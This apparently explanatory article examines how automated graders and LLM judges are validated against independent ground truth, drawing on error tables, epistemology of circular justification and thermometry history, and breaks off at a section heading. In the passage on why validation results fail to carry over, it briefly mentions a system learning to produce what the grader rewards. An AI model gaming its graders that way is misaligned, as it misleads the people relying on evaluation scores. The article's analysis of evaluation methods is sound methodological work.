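# Validating automated graders and evaluation methods against independent ground truth

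## What is an automated grader, and what does validating one mean?

An automated grader is a program that assigns a score or verdict to an AI system's output or behaviour. Developers use graders to compare models, catch faults that a new version introduces, and rank systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Some graders only compare two strings of text. Others are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and apply marking schemes with hundreds of entries.

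Validating a grader means comparing its verdicts with independent evidence about the correct ones. The *ground truth* is the correct verdict on an item, as far as anyone can establish it without the grader under test. In practice, a *reference standard*, usually an answer key or a panel of people, has to stand in for the ground truth, and it may contain errors. A *validation set* is a set of items that have verdicts from both the grader and the reference standard.

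The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items" (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). People still write the answer key, the tests or the marking scheme, but no person judges the individual answers.

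### Kinds of grader

The simplest automated grader is the exact-match checker, which passes an answer only if it is identical to the one in the key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 expert-written questions that suit automatic marking because each is multiple-choice or short-answer and has a known solution. Exact matching fails correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "1/2" where the key has "0.5".

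The usual grader for programming tasks is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and check what it returns. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model a reported issue from a popular Python project and then runs the project's test suite. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others.

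A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of using an answer key. Training adjusts it until its own labels match those in the examples. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by training Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Reward models are similar, but they output a number, higher for a better answer, and developers use them mostly to steer the training of another model. RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, contains 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, according to Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) in *Reliability without Validity*. A reward model gets a pair right when it gives the chosen answer the higher number.

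An LLM judge is a large language model used as a grader. Its prompt contains the output to be graded and usually a rubric, a written standard for what a good answer must contain. In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees only the question and one or two responses, with no reference answer, and it returns a score or picks the better response. This suits essays and advice, which have no answer key, but it leaves the judge without a correct answer to check against. In a small test on mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and added its solution to the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misgraded, so the wrong answers in the prompt had apparently influenced its verdicts.

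*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that supports the same conclusion. Removing the judges' detailed marking criteria but keeping the official answer changed nothing measurable. Removing the official answer as well raised scores and sharply reduced the judges' consistency.

Rubric scorers grade a large piece of work by making many small judgments. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers wrote each paper's rubric with one of its original authors. Each rubric is a tree whose leaves are pass-or-fail criteria, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. An LLM judge marks each criterion separately. The score at each higher node is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the root is the score for the whole attempt.

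Real evaluations often mix these. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, uses pattern matching for multiple-choice questions, an LLM judge with the answer key for short answers, and a rubric for essays. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes grading search questions by exact match first and having a judge recheck only the answers that fail to match, which reduces the number of judge calls.

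### Why they replaced people

Human marking is slow and expensive, and modern evaluations need a lot of it. Starace and colleagues found that an expert could take tens of hours to grade a single replication attempt, while their LLM judge cost about $66 per attempt. They ran six models three times on each of the 20 papers, so the main experiment alone produced 360 attempts. Grading them all would take thousands of hours of expert time, or cost roughly $24,000 with the LLM judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes simple rubric-based graders as orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than even people without special expertise. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 LLM verdicts in five weeks.

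Anthropic's developer documentation recommends using many automatically graded questions of slightly lower quality over a few graded by hand. This is good advice to the extent that the grader's mistakes are random, because random mistakes average out over a large test. Consistent bias does not. If a grader passes one wrong answer in five, it will keep doing so over ten thousand questions, and the larger test will only measure the inflated score more precisely.

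### How LLM judges gained acceptance

Automated grading of free text predates LLMs. BLEU (2002), for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), for summaries, score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written reference. Researchers accepted them because their scores tended to follow human ratings. Zheng and colleagues considered both ineffective for open-ended chatbot questions, where two good answers may share almost no phrases.

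"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Much later use of LLM judges still rests on the paper's claim that an LLM judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, a little over 80% of the time. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions written for the study, known as MT-Bench. GPT-4 and 58 human markers, mostly graduate students, then each chose between pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%.

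Those percentages leave out ties. With ties included, and with GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the humans and 63% among the humans. Neither pair of figures subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Agreement also varied with the chatbots being compared, from nearly 100% for very unevenly matched pairs to about 70% for closely matched ones, which is the situation an evaluator faces when trying to tell two good models apart.

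G-Eval and AlpacaFarm extended the idea in the same period. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), G-Eval had GPT-4 fill in forms with explicit criteria, and AlpacaFarm simulated human preference data. By 2026, Norman and colleagues were calling the LLM judge the dominant way of evaluating language models.

### Counting the errors in both directions

A single agreement rate doesn't show whether a grader errs more often by passing wrong answers or by failing right ones. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark for finding details in crowded images, includes a human audit of 1,800 automatically graded responses. The grader and the auditors agreed on more than 95% of responses in every model run, but the grader passed 851 responses and the auditors passed 793. Agreement above 95% means they disagreed on fewer than 90 responses. Because the grader passed 58 more responses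 than the auditors did, more than four in five of those disagreements must be responses that the grader passed and the auditors failed.

A two-by-two table shows the two directions separately. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and the grader's verdicts are as follows.

| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 57 | 8 | 65 |
| Grader fails | 3 | 32 | 35 |
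| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes, here 57 of 60, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of incorrect outputs that it passes, here 8 of 40, or 20%. It equals one minus specificity. The grader agrees with the ground truth on 89% of outputs, and the model's reported score is 65%, while its true score is 60%.

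A very different grader could reach the same 89%. If it passed 49 of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones, its specificity would be perfect, its sensitivity about 82%, and the reported score 49%. Someone certifying that medical advice is safe would much prefer this grader, but someone trying to collect as many usable answers as possible would not.

The error in the reported score also depends on the proportion of answers that are correct. Suppose the grader in the table is applied to a weaker model with 20 correct answers and 80 incorrect ones. At the same sensitivity and specificity, it passes 19 of the correct answers and 16 of the incorrect ones. The reported score is therefore 35%, and the overstatement grows from 5 points to 15.

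Real graders can make lopsided errors of this sort. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. The model got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. It credited 10.4% of the items that were absent and missed only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all of its errors made answers look better than they were.

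### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far an instrument gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. *Validity* is how far it measures what its users say it measures. An instrument can be reliable without being valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, which is perfectly steady but useless for measuring temperature.

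The equivalent among LLM judges is one that always prefers whichever answer comes first in the prompt. Norman and colleagues point out that such a judge would score perfectly on repeatability, because it returns the same verdict on the same prompt every time, even though its verdicts would have nothing to do with quality. They found milder cases in real models. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a repeatability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet over pairs shown in both orders, the win rate for one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

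(Usage is not uniform. The title *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* sets the two words against each other, so "reliability" there must include something of what psychologists call validity.)

Chen and colleagues turn the distinction into two conditions for a valid judge. It must keep its verdict after a harmless edit, meaning one that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and it must change its verdict when an edit changes the correct one. Meeting either condition doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A judge that never changes its verdict, for example, handles every harmless edit correctly but fails on all the others. They tested seven LLM judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, and people decided which edits changed the correct verdict. At settings where the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits, they responded to only 31.9% of the edits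 that changed the correct verdict.

Some reliability coefficients from educational testing need no reference verdicts, but they can't be used to measure how often a judge is right. Zhu examined KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the same answers. It was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on verdicts known to be free of error, so a value of 0.52 was not evidence against the judge. In Zhu's simulations, the design of the answer set alone could move the coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%. The coefficient depends mostly on the answers, so measuring the judge's accuracy still requires correct verdicts to compare against.

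### The three steps of a validation claim

A team that calls its grader validated usually has a table like the one above and plans to use the grader on something else. Justifying that use from the table requires three separate claims.

The most modest claim is that the grader agreed with the reference standard on this sample, which can be checked by counting. Errors in the reference standard can make this agreement weaker evidence of accuracy, especially errors the grader shares, because the two will agree wherever they make the same mistake.

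The second claim is that the grader would agree with the reference on the whole population the sample came from. The sample doesn't support this claim if it is too small or if someone picked it for convenience. In the example of 100 answers, the false-positive rate of 20% comes from only 40 incorrect answers, so even with random sampling the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The International Network's advice to validate automated scoring against human judgements "on a representative sample" addresses the first two claims.

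People need to know that the grader will agree with the reference on the cases where they use it next. A validation result doesn't carry over when those cases differ from the validation set in a way that affects the grader's errors. This can happen because the answers come from a newer model, a system has learned to produce what the grader rewards, or a provider has changed the model behind the grader without notice. Validating on more of the old kind of answer would narrow the range around that 20%, but it wouldn't show whether the new cases resemble the old ones.

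## Why can a grader not vouch for itself?

Validating a grader requires verdicts that did not come from it. Collecting them is usually the most laborious part of the work, so evaluators may be tempted to ask the grader how accurate it is or have it label the validation set. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this kind of move to asking a man whether he is honest. The answer is useless because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

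*Epistemic circularity* means supporting a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. Almost all philosophers agree that something is wrong with it, but they disagree about what, and some think it is occasionally acceptable. This matters here because the competing explanations rule out different validation procedures.

### The track-record argument

The simplest way to argue that a source is reliable is to point to its past successes. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) applies this *track-record argument* to sense perception. Someone checks a large, well-chosen sample of beliefs that people formed by looking, listening and so on, finds that, say, 97% were true, and concludes that sense perception is reliable.

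The difficulty is finding out which beliefs were true. Suppose someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Looking to check uses sense perception again. A camera doesn't help, because someone has to look at the photograph, and if a second instrument reads the photograph, someone has to look at that instrument. Indirect evidence has the same problem. Perception lets people make successful predictions, and independent observers mostly agree, but people learn both facts by looking and listening.

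Alston distinguishes this from logical circularity, in which an argument's conclusion is also one of its premises. The premises of the track-record argument report only that a person formed a certain belief and that the belief was true. None of them states that sense perception is reliable. But anyone who uses the argument takes that conclusion for granted in practice, because if a critic kept asking why the premises should be believed, the only answer left would eventually be that the senses are reliable.

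The circularity therefore comes from the arguer's situation. Alston notes that beings with another way to learn about trees and goldfinches could use the same premises without circularity. Likewise, "this verdict was correct" in a grader's record is good evidence if a person worked out the answer separately, but poor evidence if the answer came from the grader.

Alston wanted to defend trust in the senses against philosophers such as Laurence BonJour, who held that a perceptual belief is justified only if the believer is also justified in thinking that such beliefs are generally true.

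### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel turned the same pattern of reasoning into an objection in 2000, using a case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes. Roxanne's car has a highly reliable fuel gauge. She believes whatever it shows, though she has no idea whether it is reliable. One day the gauge reads "F", and she concludes that the tank is full. She then combines the two beliefs and concludes that the gauge read "F" when the tank was full. She repeats this many times, at many fuel levels, and finds a perfect match every time. From this she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

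Vogel was arguing against *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so her beliefs about the needle are justified. The gauge is reliable too, so her beliefs about the tank are justified, and generalising from many cases is a reliable way to reason. Since every step is reliable, reliabilism implies that she knows the gauge is reliable. Vogel thought it obvious that she doesn't know this, and concluded that the theory is false. He called her procedure bootstrapping.

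In 2002, Stewart Cohen extended the objection to every theory that lets a source provide knowledge before anyone knows that the source is reliable. Evidentialism, which makes knowledge depend on having good evidence, is one such theory unless it also requires knowing that the evidence is a reliable sign of the truth. On any such theory, a person can collect facts from a source, notice that the source got all of them right, and so come to know that it is reliable. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

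Requiring that the person also know the source is reliable does not solve the problem, because they might acquire both pieces of knowledge at once. Coherentists, for example, hold that beliefs become knowledge all at once when they fit together well enough. James Van Cleve pointed out that, on this theory, Roxanne could go through exactly the same steps and end up with a very coherent set of beliefs. To block her reasoning, we need the stronger requirement that she know the gauge is reliable *before* she learns anything from it.

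### What exactly goes wrong

One explanation is that Roxanne's procedure could not have shown the gauge to be inaccurate. She compares the gauge's reading with a belief she formed from that same reading, so the two will match whether or not the gauge is accurate.

Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick proposed a related condition for knowledge in general, called sensitivity, under which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Roxanne fails this condition because she would have trusted a bad gauge just as much. But sensitivity is too strict as a general rule. Someone who left ice cubes in the sun all afternoon surely knows that they have melted, even though that person would still think so if the ice had somehow survived. Whether a belief is sensitive also depends on the kind of failure. Alvin Goldman observed that people would notice randomly unreliable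 eyesight because it would give them many inconsistent beliefs. They might never notice eyesight that was wrong in a systematic way.

David James Barnett, in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2014), places the mistake earlier. He defends a qualified version of the view that a questionable source should not be trusted on any matter, including itself. On this view, Roxanne went wrong as soon as she believed that the tank was full, because she had no grounds for trusting the gauge about fuel.

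This explains a case that the previous account misses. A stranger asked "are you reliable?" might say no, so the question can produce a negative result, but a yes is still very weak evidence of reliability if nobody has reason to trust the stranger.

Barnett's explanation has more difficulty once Roxanne has some reason to trust the gauge. If a mechanic has tested it and told her that it is probably accurate, she can rely on its fuel readings. Comparing the gauge with itself a hundred times still shouldn't make her any surer of it, because the readings were bound to match. This can no longer be explained by saying that she had no right to trust the gauge.

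Crispin Wright puts the fault in the step from premises to conclusion. A valid argument with justified premises can still give no new support for its conclusion, because a person may need a justification for the conclusion before having any for the premises. Philosophers call this a failure of transmission. Roxanne's belief about the tank depends on the gauge being reliable, so it can't add to her reasons for thinking the gauge is reliable. Measuring the fuel directly with a dipstick doesn't depend on the gauge, so it can give her a new reason.

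That gives the right answer for Roxanne, with or without the mechanic. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for Wright's account of the senses. Wright holds that everyone is entitled by default to trust their senses, without evidence. If so, it is unclear what stops people from also using a track record to gain ordinary evidence. The account is also all or nothing, so it doesn't cover how much support Roxanne gets from a mixture of dipstick readings and self-comparisons, and real validation sets are often mixtures.

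### When circular support may be legitimate

Externalists, including reliabilists, think that people can have justified beliefs without being able to show that the source of those beliefs is reliable. Many of them accept some circular support, and Alston gave a careful argument for doing so. Suppose a perceptual belief is justified whenever it rests on experience in the normal way and nothing counts strongly against it. A person can then have justified premises for the track-record argument without having settled whether perception is reliable. From those premises, the person can reason to the conclusion that perception is reliable and become justified in believing it.

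Alston argued that a regress follows if normal experience justifies a belief only when joined to a justified belief that normal experience is reliable. By the same reasoning, that combination would need a further belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. Some condition has to be enough by itself, and Alston saw no reason why normal experience could not be that condition.

Alston accepted that the defence has limits. A circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who truly distrusts the source, because that person will also reject the premises. And a person who insists on showing that every premise is justified will eventually have to use the source's reliability as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular. In a 1993 book, Alston added that crystal-ball gazing could get the same defence as perception, because *if* it is reliable, its record can show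 that it is. The defence therefore does not help people tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. This is a serious concession here, because the reason for validating graders is to tell good ones from bad ones.

Roxanne's case counts against another suggestion, that the only thing wrong with circular arguments is that they fail to persuade. Nobody doubts the gauge, so there is nobody to persuade, yet she still seems to have learned nothing.

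Banning all circular support leads to a difficulty that ancient sceptics pointed out, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. Suppose nobody can learn anything from a source without first knowing that it is reliable, and nobody can know that it is reliable without first knowing that some of the information it provides is true. Checking one source then requires a second, which requires a third. Since people have a limited number of sources, they must eventually return to one they have already used, so the two assumptions together make knowledge impossible.

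Reid answered that people know directly, by common sense, that their faculties are reliable. This raises the question of how they know that common sense is reliable. Wright's default entitlement avoids that question, but it looks more like a practical reason to keep relying on the senses than a reason to think they are accurate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no available solution is completely satisfactory.

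Validating a grader doesn't require solving the problem of the criterion. Alston's defence applies to what he calls *basic* sources, where every otherwise good argument for a source's reliability uses premises from the source itself. Perception and memory are plausible examples. A fuel gauge isn't basic, because Roxanne can check the tank with a dipstick, and a grader isn't basic as long as people can establish some correct verdicts without it. Someone checking a grader has to trust their own eyes, memory and arithmetic, as everyone does, but doesn't have to trust the grader.

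### Weighing the evidence

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much a check is worth. Start with the odds that the gauge is reliable. For each result, work out how probable it would be if the gauge were reliable and how probable it would be if the gauge were unreliable, and divide the first number by the second. This is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds:

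new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if reliable ÷ probability of the result if unreliable)

Suppose Roxanne begins with even odds, 1 to 1. When she compares the gauge with a belief she took from it, a match is certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. After a hundred matches, the odds are 1 × 1¹⁰⁰, which is still 1 to 1.

Now suppose she uses the dipstick. A reliable gauge agrees with it 95% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, and for either kind of gauge the checks are independent of each other. Each agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9, so ten in a row multiply the odds by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. The odds that the gauge is reliable are now about 613 to 1, a probability of about 99.8%.

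Checking the gauge against the dipstick can also produce evidence that the gauge is unreliable, which is why a good result is informative. Each disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.1, so one disagreement cancels more than three agreements. Nine agreements out of ten leave odds of about 32 to 1 that the gauge is reliable. Eight leave odds of only 1.7 to 1, and with seven the odds are about 11 to 1 that it is unreliable.

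A mixture of five dipstick agreements and five self-comparisons gives odds of 1.9⁵ × 1⁵, or about 25 to 1, the same as the five dipstick agreements alone. Counting all ten as real checks would give 613 to 1, overstating the odds by a factor of almost 25.

The calculation also explains Goldman's point about different kinds of failure. Suppose Roxanne reads the gauge repeatedly within a minute to see whether the needle stays put. If a reliable gauge repeats its reading 99% of the time and an erratic one 50%, ten repeats favour the reliable gauge by more than 900 to 1. But a gauge stuck on "F" would repeat its reading every time, so the same ten repeats are no evidence against that fault. Repeatability tests on LLM judges can likewise detect erratic scoring but not an error the judge makes every time.

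Roxanne's dipstick checks have to include fuel levels at which a faulty gauge would be likely to go wrong. If she only ever checks just after filling up, a gauge stuck on "F" will agree with the dipstick every time, and the figure of 50% for an unreliable gauge will be badly wrong. The dipstick may also be faulty, so someone has to ask what it was checked against.

### Graders that supply their own evidence

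A team that asks an LLM judge how accurate it is repeats the mistake Reid described, unless accurate judges answer differently from inaccurate ones. Judges that report 90% accuracy may tend to be better than judges that report 60%, but the team can only find this out by measuring several judges against an outside standard and comparing the results with their self-ratings. Until then, nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a self-rating, and any value the self-rating has afterwards comes from that test.

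Validation labels written by the model under test are easier to mistake for real evidence, because they produce a proper-looking table. The grader in the earlier example misjudged 11 of 100 answers and had a false-positive rate of 20%. If the same model, with the same prompt, also wrote the reference labels and always gave the same verdict on the same answer, it would label the 65 answers it passed as correct and the 35 it failed as incorrect. Agreement would be 100%, the false-positive rate would be zero, and the table would show none of the 11 mistakes. If the model were a little inconsistent, agreement might fall to 97% or so, which looks more believable but only measures repeatability.

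Using the same model twice is not always this bad. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, solutions that GPT-4 had written separately helped it avoid most of its grading mistakes. The problem arises when the labels and the verdicts contain the same mistakes, which is more likely when one model produces both, though a different model may still share some of them.

Anthropic's September 2026 estimate of the share of its research led by its own models is a harder case. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share of research and development done by AI as one of three measurements meant to inform the public. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted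 them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Its model Claude investigated how the tasks were carried out and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation.

By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

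This is better evidence than Roxanne's because the ratings could have come out low, and for February they did. If the same judge rated both months by the same standard, the February figure also limits how often it could have wrongly credited Claude with leading. A judge that made this mistake on a tenth of the work Claude didn't lead would have reported about 10% for February. The limit may not hold for August, when AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. Many more tasks were probably close to the line between collaborating and leading, where a lenient judge would make most of its mistakes. Using a separate Claude model as the judge does not rule out leniency, since both models could be lenient in the same way. A direct test would be to have the staff who did the work rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and then compare the two sets of ratings.

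In the post, Anthropic announces a plan for independent evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company and monitor figures like these. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, followed with an outside assessment in November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the change.

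That supports the general picture of AI doing more of the research, but it doesn't verify the 26% figure, because development could double in speed whether Claude led 15% of the work or 40%. Readers also can't retrace most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

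### Whether calibration can remove the circularity

Calibrating a grader means using the results of an independent validation to interpret its later verdicts. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that LLM judging involves a circularity that "cannot be eliminated by improving the model or calibrating the evaluator".

Romanchuk and Bondar start with AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses actions and calls on other software, known as tools. Suppose an agent calls a tool to assess the risk of a task, and the tool is itself a language model. Its answer, "High risk", comes back through the same channel as the result of a database query, so the agent's software stores it as an observation even though nobody has observed anything. Romanchuk and Bondar call this *semantic laundering*, in which a weakly supported claim is treated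 as well supported merely because it passed through a trusted interface.

They then offer a theorem that circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions: the system treats its own statements and its tools' results as the same kind of thing, it accepts results from any kind of tool as observations, and it lets statements from language models influence which claims it accepts. They argue that the theorem applies to LLM judges because a judge and the model it grades both produce statements, not observations.

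Roxanne's dipstick shows why the claim about calibration doesn't follow. Her ten checks were a calibration, and they raised the odds from 1:1 to 613:1. An LLM judge is very different from a fuel gauge, but people can check it the same way, by comparing its verdicts with verdicts they reached without it. Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions allow for this. They count a reasoning step as raising the support for a claim if it brings in new observations, and independent human verdicts are new observations.

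Calibration also changes what the judge's verdict means. The grader described earlier passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, a pass multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, which raises the probability from 50% to about 83%. The theorem doesn't apply to a user who treats the pass this way, as a signal with a known error rate, because it assumes a system that accepts the pass as an observation without accounting for what produced it.

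Romanchuk and Bondar's remedy is to label tools by type. In their sample code, a confirmed result from a sensor or database counts as strong evidence, and anything from a language model always counts as weak. But a fuel gauge is a sensor, and Roxanne still didn't know whether to believe hers. A sensor's result is strong evidence mainly because it has been confirmed, and people can confirm a judge's accuracy too. A judge that matched careful human verdicts on 990 of 1,000 randomly chosen answers would deserve more trust on similar answers than a sensor that nobody had tested.

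Their criticism does apply to a second pattern they describe, in which one language model makes a claim, another approves it, and the software marks the claim as "validated". If nobody has compared either model with anything else, the approval's likelihood ratio is unknown, and it may be close to 1 if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

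## What can serve as ground truth, and what if it is wrong too?

People validate a grader by comparing it with a reference standard they assume is accurate. They can choose among several kinds of reference standard, and any of them can be wrong. The harm this does depends on how often the reference is wrong and whether it is wrong about the same items as the grader.

### The standards in use

| Reference standard | What it establishes | How it fails |
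|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement follows from stated axioms | The formal statement may not match the intended claim |
| Program execution | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Other inputs may behave differently, and the expected results may be wrong |
| Known answer | The final answer matches the key | The key may contain errors, and a bad method can reach a right answer |
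| Expert panel | Qualified people reached this verdict | Experts overlook things, disagree and share blind spots |
| Adjudicated label | A further reader chose between conflicting verdicts | Mistakes that the first readers shared never reach the adjudicator |
| Later outcome | What happened after people acted on the output | It arrives late, depends partly on chance, and is missing for outputs nobody used |

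Where it applies, a machine-checked proof is the strongest of these forms of ground truth. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), by the language's chief architect, describes a small trusted kernel, the part of the software that accepts or rejects a proof. Other programs can check the same proof independently, so a mathematician doesn't have to rely on a single program.

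On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to a news item in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

A kernel would catch a sign error in the middle of a proof, because the next step would not follow, but a human reader may miss it. One day was also hardly enough time to read the other 719 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors remain in them.

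Mathematicians can't personally verify every result that new work depends on, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". With a formal proof, they can build on a result wherever it appeared.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement translates the original problem faithfully. If the sign error is in the statement itself, a flawless proof of the wrong theorem will pass. People still have to check the translation, but that is much less work than checking the proof. An earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, includes a file that lists the twelve main results with the name of each formal statement and the axioms it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking the translation reads twelve statements instead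 of 249 pages.

Testing a program gives weaker evidence that it is correct than a proof does. De Moura describes an AI system that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The new version passed the library's test suite, which showed that it worked on the tested inputs. The system then proved the code correct for every possible input. Most programs have no such proof, so evaluators usually have to rely on tests.

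Later outcomes are often closest to what people care about. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of research on self-improving AI systems, cites a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, yet the robot never managed the target task. But people see outcomes only for the outputs they use. If a hospital discards every treatment plan that a grader fails, it never learns how many would have worked.

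Essays, advice and most conversation have no proof, test or answer key, and their outcomes are hard to trace, so evaluators fall back on expert opinion. For hidden behaviours in models, researchers sometimes create the ground truth by training a known fault into a model.

### How thermometry managed without a prior standard

Someone had to make the first trustworthy thermometer without another thermometer to check it against. Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is a history of how scientists did this. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, lays out what Chang calls the *problem of nomic measurement* in four steps:

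1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y.
4. We can't test that law by experiment, because we would need to know the values of X already.

The problem had practical consequences. Suppose thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

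In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts at the freezing and boiling points to give a mixture exactly halfway between them, which was 40 degrees on his scale, where water boiled at 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so mercury seemed the best choice. However, his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

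Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, used a more modest test called *comparability*. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made with ordinary glass read 354.0°C. Regnault then compared two air thermometers that held air at different densities, and they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees up to about 340°C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

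The test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. If two thermometers disagree about the same bath, at least one is wrong. Agreement is therefore necessary for accuracy but not sufficient, because the instruments may all be wrong in the same way. Two well-made water thermometers would presumably agree, and both would read 26 where mercury reads 50. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees near 320°C. If thermometers of each type had agreed perfectly with others of the same type, comparability could not have decided between the types. Granados Mateo writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct.

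Regnault's apparatus used mercury thermometers, a kind of instrument he had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate, because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers were reasonably good at the temperatures involved. A flawed instrument can still help establish a standard if its errors barely affect the result.

Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. Scientists use standards they know are imperfect to build better ones, and then correct the old standards. Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. The readings converged around −40°C. This agreement is better evidence than agreement among instruments of one type, because instruments that work in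 different ways are less likely to share a fault.

Asking one LLM judge the same question in five wordings is like changing the glass in a mercury thermometer. Disagreement would reveal a problem, but the answers could also agree because the judge made the same mistake each time. Agreement between the judge, a program that runs the code and an engineer who reads it would be much more like Pouillet's result.

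### The regress of evaluators

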